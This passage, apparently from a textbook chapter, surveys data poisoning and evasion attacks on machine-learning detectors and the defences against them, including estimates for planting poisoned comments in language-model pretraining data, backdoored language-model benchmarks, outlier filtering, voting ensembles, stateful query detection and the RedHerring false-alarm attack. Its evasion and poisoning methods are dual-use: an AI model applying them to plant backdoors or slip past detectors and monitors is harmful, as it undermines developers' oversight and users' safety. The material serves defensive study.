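Souly et al. and Hu et al. put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to publish them and hope that a developer's software collects and keeps them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi et al., 2026) estimates how likely that is when the attacker posts comments on other people's web pages, as propagandists already do. The study simulated the comments on stored copies of pages and did not poison any real site.

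Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to post on a random page gets a comment into the training data. To plant 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The attacker may need to try more pages than this, because the estimate treats every comment section as open, but some sites require an account or check comments before publishing them.

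Graf and colleagues also trained models on text in which planted comments favoured one company over a competitor, such as Pfizer over Moderna. The resulting models favoured that company too. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the preference, and did so more in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend: larger models kept more of the backdoor. The two studies differ in the behaviour they planted, the size of their models and the later training, so neither trend is a safe guide to the much larger models now in use. A general preference may also be easier to remove than a backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning data can contain opinions about companies but will almost never contain the attacker's trigger.

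## Protecting the training data

Later training sometimes weakens the effects of poisoned data, but not reliably. Defenders therefore try to keep poisoned data out of the training set, limit its effect on the model, and check the model for damage before deploying it.

### Before training: sources and labels

The simplest precaution is to record who submitted each sample, when it arrived, who or what labelled it, and which versions of the model were trained on it. If a defender later finds a poisoned sample, they can use the record to find everything else from the same submitter, though the record does not show whether a given sample is poisoned.

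A defender can also limit how much one source contributes to the training data. If the building firm's filter in the earlier example had learned from at most 20 messages per sender, the rival's 500 messages would have raised the spam probability of "tender" to only about 0.13, instead of 0.63. A rival with 25 sending addresses could still get all 500 messages into the training data, so the limit works only where new identities are hard to obtain.

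Waiting before training on new data helps when its labels become more accurate over time. Suppose customers report 90% of missed frauds within 30 days. A bank that waits 30 days before labelling a payment as legitimate will mislabel only a tenth of the missed frauds. It can train on reported frauds immediately, but if all its newest examples are frauds, the model may learn to treat anything new, such as a shop that opened last week, as a sign of fraud.

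Some labels come from weak evidence. Ramirez and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker sends ordinary-looking messages from a blacklisted address. The system labels them as spam because of the address, and the filter then learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

Using several labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) took harmless Android apps and added a tiny file that antivirus products already detected as malicious. The file did no harm inside the apps, but an average of 20 products flagged each altered app, a level of agreement that researchers commonly accept as proof of malware. The products agreed because they all detected the same file. Running the apps in a sandbox would have been a better check, since they did nothing harmful.

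Lan and colleagues then simulated an attack on the reputation of one app, TikTok. They labelled five slightly altered copies of its feature list as malware and added them to the training data, where they made up 0.015% of the total. With false-alarm rates set at 1%, each of the five detectors tested flagged the real TikTok as malware in at least 80% of trials.

Platforms that learn from users' reports can weight each reporter by past accuracy. For a user who has made *n* reports, of which moderators upheld *u*, one possible weight is

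(*u* + 1) / (*n* + 20)

Reports from a new account get a weight of 0.05, and those from a user with 90 reports upheld out of 100 get 0.76. In the earlier example of a hostile campaign against a minority group, false reports raised the share of posts labelled abusive to 33%. If those reports came from new accounts, this weighting would limit the share to the equivalent of 4.5%. However, attackers can build up a good record first. If each false report came from an account with 20 upheld reports and none rejected, the share would be about 19%. The weights should affect only training, because a first-time reporter may be the victim of a real threat that a moderator needs to look at.

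### During selection: harmful samples and outliers

Nelson and colleagues, who showed how to poison the SpamBayes filter, also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It tests each new message before the filter learns from it:

1. Train a filter on a small set of trusted messages and count its errors on other trusted messages.
2. Add the new message to the training set, retrain and count again.
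3. Repeat with different trusted messages and average the change.
4. Reject the new message if it causes too many extra errors.

Suppose a filter makes 2 errors on 50 trusted messages. Adding an ordinary spam message to its training set might raise the number of errors to 3, while adding one containing a whole dictionary might raise it to 9. The defender keeps the training set small so that a single message has a visible effect.

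RONI detects only damage that shows up on the trusted messages. An attack meant to block one future bid may not affect how the filter classifies those messages, and a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Samples that have little effect individually can also do harm together. Retraining several times for every sample is practical for a small spam filter but not for a large model.

Outlier filters are faster because they examine the samples without retraining for each one. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters. Each discards the 5% of samples in each class that score worst on one measure:

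- distance from the centre of the class
- distance from that centre along the line joining the centres of the two classes
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the main directions in which the data vary
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour

Existing attacks failed against these five filters, but Koh and colleagues designed attacks that got past all of them by combining two methods. One was to place the poison in a few tight clusters. Each poisoned sample then has close neighbours, and the model is more likely to fit the whole cluster, which lowers the loss on each sample. Clustering can also make the poison's direction look like one of the main directions in the data.

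The two filters based on class centres are harder to fool this way, because a small amount of poison barely moves a centre. The attack therefore searches for the most damaging samples within the filters' limits. For common linear models, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct samples, one in each class and repeated as often as necessary, can do as much damage as any more varied set of the same size. Removing exact duplicates would not stop the attack, because the attacker can vary the copies slightly.

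Adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, despite filters meant to remove such examples. This is a worst case, because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. The models were also simple and are now old.

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, a study of Windows malware detectors, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (October 2026) found a similar weakness. They kept the trigger's features fixed and varied only the values the attacker gave them. They used Isolation Forest, a filter that repeatedly splits the data at random and treats samples isolated after few splits as outliers. Poison made up 1% of the training data. The table shows attack success without the filter, then the share of poison the filter would have removed, both in per cent.

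| Trigger values | 2018 data | 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 97.9, 100 | 99.1, 100 |
| High but not extreme | 93.7, 6.3 | 92.7, 29.1 |
| Often found together | 79.3, 1.1 | 98.9, 10.3 |

The filter would have completely stopped the attack that used rare values, but it would hardly have hindered the attack in the last row. Utomo and colleagues changed only feature lists, though they only altered features that an attacker could plausibly set in a real program.

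Defenders can also use clustering to find poison. An attacker who cannot control labels has to hide poison among samples labelled harmless. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) group those samples by their most important features and assume that the largest cluster is clean. They train a model on that cluster and all the malicious samples, then repeatedly add the clusters that the model fits best and retrain, until 80% of the clusters are included. Poison tends to be among the clusters left over, because a model that has not learned the trigger fits poisoned samples badly.

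In tests on botnet traffic, discarding the remaining clusters cut attack success to 6.5% or less. More of the poisoned data got through when the attacker designed it to resemble normal traffic, but that attack was also weaker. The method needs no trusted data, which is an advantage because experts take a long time to check security data.

### During training: robust statistics

A defender can use a training method that a few bad samples cannot influence much, instead of deciding which samples to remove. If nine hourly traffic readings are each 100 and a tenth, poisoned reading is 1,000, the average is 190 but the median is still 100. Robust statistics extends this idea to data with many features.

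*SPECTRE*, a defence for image models, estimates the average and normal variation of the clean data using methods that resist outliers. It then rescales the data so that normal variation is equal in every direction, which makes a direction shared by the poisoned samples easier to see. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also lists SEVER, which applies robust statistics to the training process to find samples whose gradients pull the model in an unusual direction.

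Such methods have transferred poorly to malware detection. According to Severi and colleagues, earlier attempts failed because they worked on the original features rather than the representation a neural network learns. Many security models are decision trees, which have no such representation. The guarantees from robust statistics also depend on assumptions about the clean data. They generally concern average performance, so an attacker could still get a single chosen file through.

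### During training: many models and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee for each verdict. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a part using only the sample's contents, so an inserted sample enters one part and can change only one model's vote.

Suppose *n*₁ models vote for the winning answer and *n*₂ for the runner-up. In the worst case, each inserted sample moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the verdict survives *r* insertions as long as

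*n*₁ − *r* > *n*₂ + *r*

If 50 models vote 36 to 14 that a file is malicious, ten inserted samples can at most narrow the vote to 26 to 24, and an eleventh could produce a tie. Deleting a sample also changes at most one vote, while altering one counts as a deletion and an insertion. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data.

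The cost is that each model learns from much less data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi got these results:

| Number of models | Training images per model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 45% | None |

Handwritten digits are easier than photographs to learn from few examples. On the digits, 1,200 models were 96% accurate, and half the predictions withstood 448 changes to the training data. Malware detection is probably more like the photographs, because a new family may have only 100 known samples, which would give each of 50 models just two.

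Near-duplicates weaken the assumption that the attacker can insert only a few samples. Changing a single byte of a file can move it to a different part. If the formula spreads files evenly, 50 slightly different copies will reach about 32 of the 50 models on average, far more than the 11 needed to threaten a 36 to 14 vote. Spam and malware campaigns routinely produce thousands of variants. A defender could assign samples by submitter instead, so that the guarantee depended on the number of dishonest submitters rather than files, but an attacker with many accounts could still reach many models.

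*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample to train several models according to a fixed plan. Much larger improvements may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting schemes of this kind that use the most data-efficient learning method are within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

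### After training: searching for backdoors

*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find backdoors that ordinary tests miss. The method compares the suspect model with a second one trained on a small trusted dataset. For each feature, it finds the smallest change that makes each model classify malicious traffic as harmless. If the size of that change differs greatly between the two models, the feature may be the trigger.

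Comparing the suspect model with clean models matters because clean models are also sensitive to some features. When the trigger was the rate of returning packets, a search of the suspect model alone ranked that feature 21st, while the comparison ranked it first. For another trigger, the right feature came second. The researchers had poisoned these models themselves, so they knew the backdoors were there. Deciding whether an unknown model has a backdoor is harder, because some feature will always rank first, even in a clean model.

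Spelter and colleagues then removed the neurons that responded most to the trigger and retrained briefly on clean data. This cut attack success to between 1% and 3% at most poisoning levels. With 0.005% of the training data poisoned, however, attack success fell only from 100% to 26%.

Retraining a model on clean data is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor without first finding the neurons responsible for it. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary retraining left a backdoor in a Windows malware detector over 99% effective. Its method trains a new model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity, identifies the neurons that matter most for this, and reverses the updates to those neurons during part of the retraining. Attack success fell to 15–18% for Windows malware and 1–13% for Android malware. However, the Windows detector's error rate on ordinary files rose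 from about 1% to 3.5%, which would be too high for many products if the extra errors were false alarms.

Detecting backdoors without knowing the attack is also difficult outside security. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest to tell clean image models from backdoored ones using only the model and a few clean images. An existing method was about 60% accurate, and the winning entry improved on it substantially. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for testing whether a defence can recover the trigger. Some of these models behaved unusually on tests of truthfulness, so side effects may reveal some backdoors.

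### Comparing versions and rolling back

Before releasing a retrained model, a defender can run it and the previous model on the same trusted files. Suppose the two models disagree on 200 of 100,000 files, and 150 of those come from one software company. Overall accuracy has barely changed, but the cluster is a good reason to check recent training samples that resemble that company's programs.

Gradual poisoning can go undetected at every update if each new model is compared only with the previous version, because the two differ so little. Defenders should therefore also compare each new model with a much older version. A backdoor may still pass both comparisons.

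If a new model turns out to be poisoned, the quickest remedy is to restore an earlier one. The defender needs the old model, its threshold and the software that computes its features, as well as a record of when the poisoned samples arrived, since they may have affected last month's model too. The old model will miss threats that appeared after it was trained, so restoring it is only a stopgap until the defender can remove the bad samples and retrain.

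### New threats look like poison

Any filter that removes unusual samples risks removing the ones that matter most for training a detector. A small cluster of poisoned samples can look just like the first samples of a new malware family, which are few, similar to one another and unlike most of the data.

Filtering unusual records out of the training data could also remove rare attacks. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a network dataset of about 3.5 million flows, of which 246 come from computer worms. A filter that discarded the most unusual 1% would remove about 35,000 flows. These could include all 246 worm flows, and overall accuracy would hardly change.

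Filtering the training data can fail to stop an attack and also make a detector worse. Lan and colleagues tried a filter that compares each sample's label with those of its nearest neighbours. It did not protect TikTok at a 1% false-alarm rate, because the poisoned copies were one another's neighbours and all had the same false label. For some detectors, the filter also reduced the share of real malware caught, even when the data was not poisoned.

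Defenders can keep suspicious samples but reduce their influence. Severi and colleagues tried replacing the most important features of suspicious clusters with values from trusted clusters, leaving the other features unchanged. On botnet traffic, attacks succeeded up to 11% of the time with this method, compared with 6.5% when suspicious clusters were discarded, but it generally caused fewer false alarms and preserved more of the detector's accuracy.

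Apurba and colleagues also found that ranking suspicious examples lower worked better than removing them. Their detector is a language model that looks up similar past traffic before it classifies a flow. With 1% of the stored examples poisoned, the defended system performed as well as the undefended one had on clean data. With 30% poisoned, it reached 57% of that level. The detector was much less accurate than ordinary decision trees, so the result supports the method of handling suspicious examples more than it supports the detector.

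When a sample's features don't show whether it is a new threat or an attempt to poison the training data, its source can help. Unusual files from several unconnected customers are more likely to be a new threat than if they all come from one new account. Until an analyst or a sandbox has examined the files, the defender can block exact copies without training the model on them.

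## Defences outside the model

Holding unusual files until an analyst has examined them protects a system without changing its model. Raff and colleagues, whose break-even calculation appeared earlier alongside the face-recognition frauds, argue that most companies should try such measures before paying for a hardened model.

### The argument against hardening first

An ordinary model makes some everyday errors and loses to every attack. A hardened model stops the attacks but makes more everyday errors, and Raff and colleagues put the computing needed to train it at 100 to 1,000 times as much. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by hardening, *p* the share of decisions that involve an attack, *c*ₙ the cost of an everyday error and *c*ₐ the cost of a successful attack. Leaving out the training bill, hardening pays if

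*c*ₐ · *p* · (*A* − *z*) > *c*ₙ · (1 − *p*) · *z*

The earlier example, with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of decisions, assumed that an attack costs as much as an everyday error, but Raff and colleagues concede that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude. A bank can often recover a loan made by mistake to an honest person, but not money that a criminal has moved abroad. If an attack costs ten times as much as an everyday error, the hardened model can be almost nine percentage points less accurate, instead of just under one, and still be the better choice.

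Their alternatives to hardening include:

- asking for something costly, such as a payment card or a verified identity, before the model gives any answer
- adding handwritten rules that are hard to get round
- retraining regularly, so that an attack built against the old model expires
- having experts check a random sample of decisions
- signing each training example and its label cryptographically, so that later tampering shows

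They apply these to eight reported cases. For the Shanghai tax fraud, they suggest registering companies in person and issuing each a cryptographic key. For a printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition, they point out that any human guard would look more closely at an obvious sticker. Cylance's antivirus product is the exception because anyone could install it at home and study it, so they consider hardening one of the few workable remedies.

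They also make exceptions for banks, governments, companies whose models customers build into other products, and anyone whose model or data has already leaked. These exceptions cover a large part of cyber-social security. The argument is weakest where a model acts immediately and nobody reviews the result, as when a mail server delivers a message or a bank releases a payment. A random check a week later can't recover the money. Sampling also misses rare attacks. If 300 checked decisions contain no attack, the attack rate is probably below about 1%, but that could still mean 10,000 attacks in a million decisions.

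Some of the other measures have gaps too. Quarterly retraining does little to stop an attacker who can learn to evade a network detector in an hour. Signed labels don't stop backdoors planted in harmless programs, because those labels are correct. In 2023, Raff and colleagues also rated poisoning as unrealistic, two years before the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

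### Hiding the score

Proofpoint's email filter used to write its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the model and use it to write malicious emails that scored well. Removing the scores from the headers prevents this attack and has little effect on honest users, although a sender whose mail keeps disappearing has one less clue why.

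A detector that hides its scores still shows the attacker its verdict. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that attacks using only verdicts often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. That figure comes from image models, where the attacker wants a barely visible change. Padding Windows malware with harmless content got most of it past one detector in about 30 queries, so hiding scores gives little protection when attackers can make large changes.

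### Limiting and linking queries

OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit software-security group, gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries. With a rate limit of one query a minute per account, the attack would take about 167 hours from one account but just over eight hours from 20. The operator can prevent this speed-up by also capping total use, but the attacker's queries can then crowd out those of legitimate users. Rate limits do not stop attacks that are developed on a substitute model, without querying the target, and then transferred to it. They are also unsuitable for systems that must answer every request, such as emergency dispatch.

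For many attackers the number of queries matters less than how many of them the system blocks. A social network lets a user upload hundreds of holiday pictures but may close an account after a few forbidden ones. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore write the cost of an attack as

*Q*total · *c*₀ + *Q*flagged · *c*flagged

where *c*₀ is the small cost of any query and *c*flagged is the much larger extra cost of a blocked one. In all the existing attacks they measured, the classifier flagged at least half of the queries. One of the quickest, RayS, typically needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. If an account survives three flagged uploads, that attack uses up about 80 accounts.

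Attackers can reduce the number of flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Suppose the classifier's boundary lies somewhere among 1,000 steps between a permitted image and a forbidden one. Repeatedly halving the interval finds the boundary in about ten queries, roughly half of them flagged. Moving one step at a time from the permitted side takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Using this idea, Debenedetti and colleagues cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The improved RayS attack needed only two to three times as many unflagged queries. Another attack needed at least 350 times as many, which is worthwhile only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as damaging to the attacker as an ordinary one. Severe penalties for blocked uploads therefore slow attackers down, but they fall equally on an honest user whom the classifier has misjudged several times.

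A defender can also try to detect the repeated queries an attacker makes while searching for an adversarial input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for runs of near-identical ones. Their detector kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could evade it by spreading queries over many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) instead compares short fingerprints of every query across all users and rejects close matches.

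However, an attacker can learn from each rejection that two queries were too similar. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used rejections to learn how far apart queries had to be, then spaced the rest of the attack accordingly. Their best attacks succeeded almost every time against four such defences, including one for malware. Earlier attacks had almost always failed against the strongest of the four.

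Honest users also send similar queries, such as successive frames from a security camera, so Lee and colleagues add a second test that checks whether the model's scores follow a trend. An attacker's scores tend to follow one because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, while scores for camera frames should not. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their system caught practically all attack queries, and 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless. Blacklight caught 91% of attack queries, and 42% of the queries it flagged were harmless. The evaluation covered only images. A software company that submits every nightly build to a malware scanner might produce both similar queries and drifting scores.

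Similarity between queries is a poorer sign of an attack for malware, because attackers insert whole pieces of harmless programs instead of making tiny changes. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several signs of an attack, including unusual combinations of features, and pools the queries of all users. Rashid and Such report that this cut evasion by more than 80% for Android and Windows malware, though their tests altered lists of features rather than working programs.

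### Detectors that read different evidence

Suppose a file scanner and a behavioural detector each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the same files fool both, they jointly miss 10%, and the second detector has added nothing except its false alarms. In general, the joint miss rate is

0.01 + 0.09ρ

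where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, halfway between the two cases.

The correlation between two detectors' misses on ordinary malware is only a starting point, because an attacker looks for files that fool both. If each attempt has a 1% chance of evading both detectors, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Layers therefore work best when attempts are limited and when a change that helps evade one detector is useless against the other. Padding a file, for example, does not help against a behavioural detector.

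Using two detectors can cause more false alarms for honest users. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, blocking every file that either one flags would block up to 2% of them. If the detectors' errors were independent, blocking only files that both flag would nearly eliminate false alarms but raise the miss rate to 19%.

The software that connects the detectors can also fail. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and found that the weaknesses often lay in the rules for combining several models' outputs. One model would fail to stop an invalid input, and the next would process it. The Gmail attack, which sent a file to the wrong scanner, exploited a similar weakness. Evtimov and colleagues also observed that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with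 complete knowledge of the system, and recommended locking them out after several wrong inputs. They report no measurements of how much this helps.

### Alarms that are meant to be false

Some systems supplement the classifier that identifies abusive posts with a separate detector, which checks only whether someone has altered the text to fool the classifier. A moderator then examines the posts the detector flags.

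*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack on this arrangement that alters a text so that the attack detector raises an alarm while the classifier still gives the correct answer. A moderator who keeps finding the classifier's verdicts correct may stop trusting the alarms, and the operator may switch the detector off.

The three detectors in the study work differently:

- WDR removes each word in turn and looks for unusual changes in the classifier's output.
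- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises an alarm if the classifier's confidence falls noticeably.
- UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the text's numerical form and raises an alarm if the verdict flips, since attacked texts tend to lie near the boundary.

RedHerring finds the words that most affect the classifier's prediction and uses a language model to generate words to insert beside them. It keeps an insertion that triggers the detector without changing the classifier's prediction. It needs both models' scores to do this, so hiding the scores would at least make the attack harder.

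The table shows by how many percentage points the detectors' accuracy fell, averaged over three classifiers for each dataset.

| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics of news items) | 26.4 | 48.4 | 45.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 20.3 | 71.2 | 20.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 53.5 | 70.1 | 48.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 54.5 | 59.7 | 41.3 |
| Average | 38.7 | 62.3 | 39.0 |

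The classifiers' own accuracy rose by three to eight points on average, because the attack rejected any word that would have misled them. Short texts were the easiest to use, which matters for social media posts. However, none of the datasets contains abuse or spam.

Three people then saw both models' outputs and judged whether each text had been attacked. Their majority judgement matched the detector's output on 41% of RedHerring texts, 67% of texts from an ordinary attack and 87% of unaltered texts. This result shows disagreement across 120 texts but doesn't establish a lasting loss of trust. The alarms were also correct in one sense, because software had altered the texts. A platform could reduce the damage by telling moderators that an alarm means the text may have been altered, not that the classifier is wrong.

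Rusert also tried ignoring the alarm whenever the classifier was at least about 90% confident. On AG News, this raised FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but lowered its detection of ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%. An attacker who knew the rule would look for evasions that leave the classifier confident. Retraining WDR on RedHerring texts helped much less, raising its accuracy under a new attack from 11.0% to 16.4% with one classifier.

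### Thresholds for an attacker who responds

Defenders usually choose a threshold from past data, as though attackers would not adapt to it. They can instead treat the choice as a Stackelberg game, a model from game theory in which the defender commits to a threshold after working out how an attacker who sees it would best respond.

Suppose a missed attack costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses before attackers respond | Misses after | Cost before | Cost after |
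|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 40 | 60 | 410 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 2 | 10 | 80 | 160 |

A threshold of 0.9 works better on past data, but 0.7 works much better once attackers respond, because altering their messages enough to score below it would spoil many of them. The lower threshold also causes 50 more false alarms, which affect honest users.

Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld (2018), in *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks*, extended this to a whole network. Every account has its own threshold, and a message that an account's detector flags spreads no further from there. The defender chooses all the thresholds together to maximise

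α · (spread of harmless messages) − (1 − α) · (spread of malicious messages)

where α sets how much the defender cares about not blocking harmless messages. The attacker picks the account from which to start and alters the message within a fixed budget, so that it spreads quickly and no detector on the network flags it. Solving this exactly is impractical. The method therefore supposes in turn that the attack starts at each account, works out thresholds for that case, lets the attacker reply freely and keeps the thresholds that do best.

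In the model, the attacker has complete knowledge of the thresholds, the classifier, the network and how fast messages travel along each link, which is a cautious assumption. Other assumptions favour the defender. The attacker starts from only one account and sends the original message unaltered if no permitted change evades every detector. A real propagandist would settle for a version that evaded most of them.

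In tests, the method beat both a single threshold for everyone and ordinary retraining on attacked messages, except when the attacker could change almost nothing. Its advantage was largest on networks with a few very well-connected accounts. But the tests used artificial networks of 64 accounts, with emails from an old spam collection as the posts. Separate thresholds would also be hard to justify to users, since a platform might block one person's post and allow the same words from somebody with fewer followers.

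### Checks after admission

A system can also let a doubtful object in but restrict what it can do. A new program may run without access to other files, and a new account may post but not send messages to strangers. Attackers must then behave well for longer, which delays what they gain from the attack, but honest newcomers face the same restrictions.

OWASP recommends recording the model's version, input, output and user for every decision, so that investigators can trace what an attacker did. It also recommends preparing responses in advance, ranging from closer monitoring to suspending an account or restoring an earlier model. It warns that aggressive automatic responses disrupt legitimate use.

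Later checks help only if the harm is slow or reversible. A bank can make time for them by delaying payments. Suppose customers make 10,000 payments a day to new recipients, of which 20 are fraudulent. Holding them all overnight delays 9,980 honest payments. If 15 of the frauds are among the 500 largest payments, holding only those 500 delays 485 honest payments and still gives the bank a chance to stop most of the frauds. Thieves would then split their payments to stay under the size limit, so the bank should apply the limit to the total sent rather than to each payment.

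### Human review and appeal

Many systems act automatically on high scores and send items with intermediate scores to human reviewers. If a platform removes posts above 0.9 and reviews those between 0.7 and 0.9, an attacker will aim for just under 0.7. If reviewers also check a small random sample of lower-scoring posts, no score guarantees that a post will escape review. Attackers can also fill the review queue with doubtful but harmless posts, so the queue needs limits per account and should be ordered by possible harm, so that reviewers see a threat against a named person before they see advertisements.

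People whom the model has confidently misjudged need a way to appeal, because review before a decision doesn't help them. The operator has to plan for the time appeals take when choosing the threshold. On a platform with a million accounts, the combined bot detector described earlier would wrongly flag about 123,500 genuine users. If half of them appealed and each appeal took five minutes, reviewing them would take more than 5,100 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A platform that cannot provide that much reviewing time should close fewer accounts automatically, or begin with a milder step, such as asking the user to confirm their identity.

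Users also need an explanation to appeal, but explanations can give attackers information that the platform wants to hide. A platform can tell a user which post it removed and which rule the post supposedly broke, without revealing the score or the words that raised it. Determined attackers will still learn something from the outcome, but they can already see that their post has disappeared. The person who hears the appeal should judge the post independently, not just confirm that the model's score was high.

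After a successful appeal, the operator should restore the post or account, remove any penalty that would count against the user later, and look for other people flagged for the same reason. It should also correct the label before the next retraining, or the model may learn its own mistake and repeat it. The appeal should not exempt the account from future checks, because attackers would then use harmless posts to win exemptions.

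The number of successful appeals understates the number of errors because many people never complain. Someone who has lost access to unemployment benefit may not have the time or documents to contest a failed face check. Operators therefore need to review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed and compare error rates between groups of users. They should also offer people whom the automated check repeatedly rejects another way to verify their identity, such as an in-person appointment.

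## What attackers do in practice

An operator's spending on these defences should depend partly on how often people attack its models, but nobody has published a reliable rate. The evidence comes from a few companies' descriptions of their own systems, surveys of people who build or protect such systems, and public collections of incidents.

### Simple tricks against real systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers usually get past security models with simple tricks instead of the optimisation methods that researchers study. The group, which included staff of Meta and the security company Norton, drew on evidence that outsiders rarely see.

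Their first case is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers:

1. Automation: is a script or bot making the request?
2. Access: is the account fake or stolen?
3. Activity: does the account behave like a spammer, for example by posting too fast?
4. Application: does the content itself break the rules, for example on nudity or hate speech?

Researchers mostly attack models of the kind found in the fourth layer, but a spammer has to get through all four layers and usually cannot tell which one stopped a post. The first layer also blocks the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks need. Spammers cannot easily avoid the earlier layers by posting less, because a single spam post earns so little. This reasoning applies less well to threats, because someone who wants to frighten one person needs only one post from an ordinary account, which leaves only the fourth layer to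 stop it.

The second case concerns phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The word "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. They then examined a commercial detector that classifies web pages by their appearance. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent the 9,174 it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. Most of the others were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

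| What the phisher did | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Altered the company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped it | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Overlaid or repeated forms and images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised words such as "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

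Some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks needs a gradient, and phishers have used some of them against text-recognition software for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that, without asking the phishers, they cannot prove how these pages were made.

A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that fooled it completely would have received a confident "harmless" score and never reached the analysts. The sample therefore shows what partly successful phishers do. It is also small, so even if the phishers computed none of the 100 pages, computed attacks could still make up about 3% of similar ones.

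The other two cases are contests. In 2021, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, until seven detectors each gave a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams succeeded with every page. The two-person winning team used 320 queries but finished on day 42, after watching its rivals' results on a public leaderboard. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably automating most of the work. Researchers who count only queries would call the winners' attack the most efficient, but a criminal might well prefer the third-placed contestant's or the fourth team's.

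In the 2020 contest, attackers altered 50 malicious Windows programs. The winning defence stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector by placing them inside other programs.

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Images were the test data in 63% of them, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real system. The group makes four recommendations:

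- Describe what the attacker knows and can change across the whole system, including any software that processes the input before the model does. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" should go, because papers use them in conflicting ways.
- Estimate the costs to attacker and defender, including human time and expertise. More than a quarter of the papers did not mention costs at all.
- Bring companies and researchers together, for example by publishing outlines of real systems or rewarding people who report weaknesses.
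- Publish the code, and treat errors in it as something to learn from. Only about half of the papers had released theirs.

### What practitioners report

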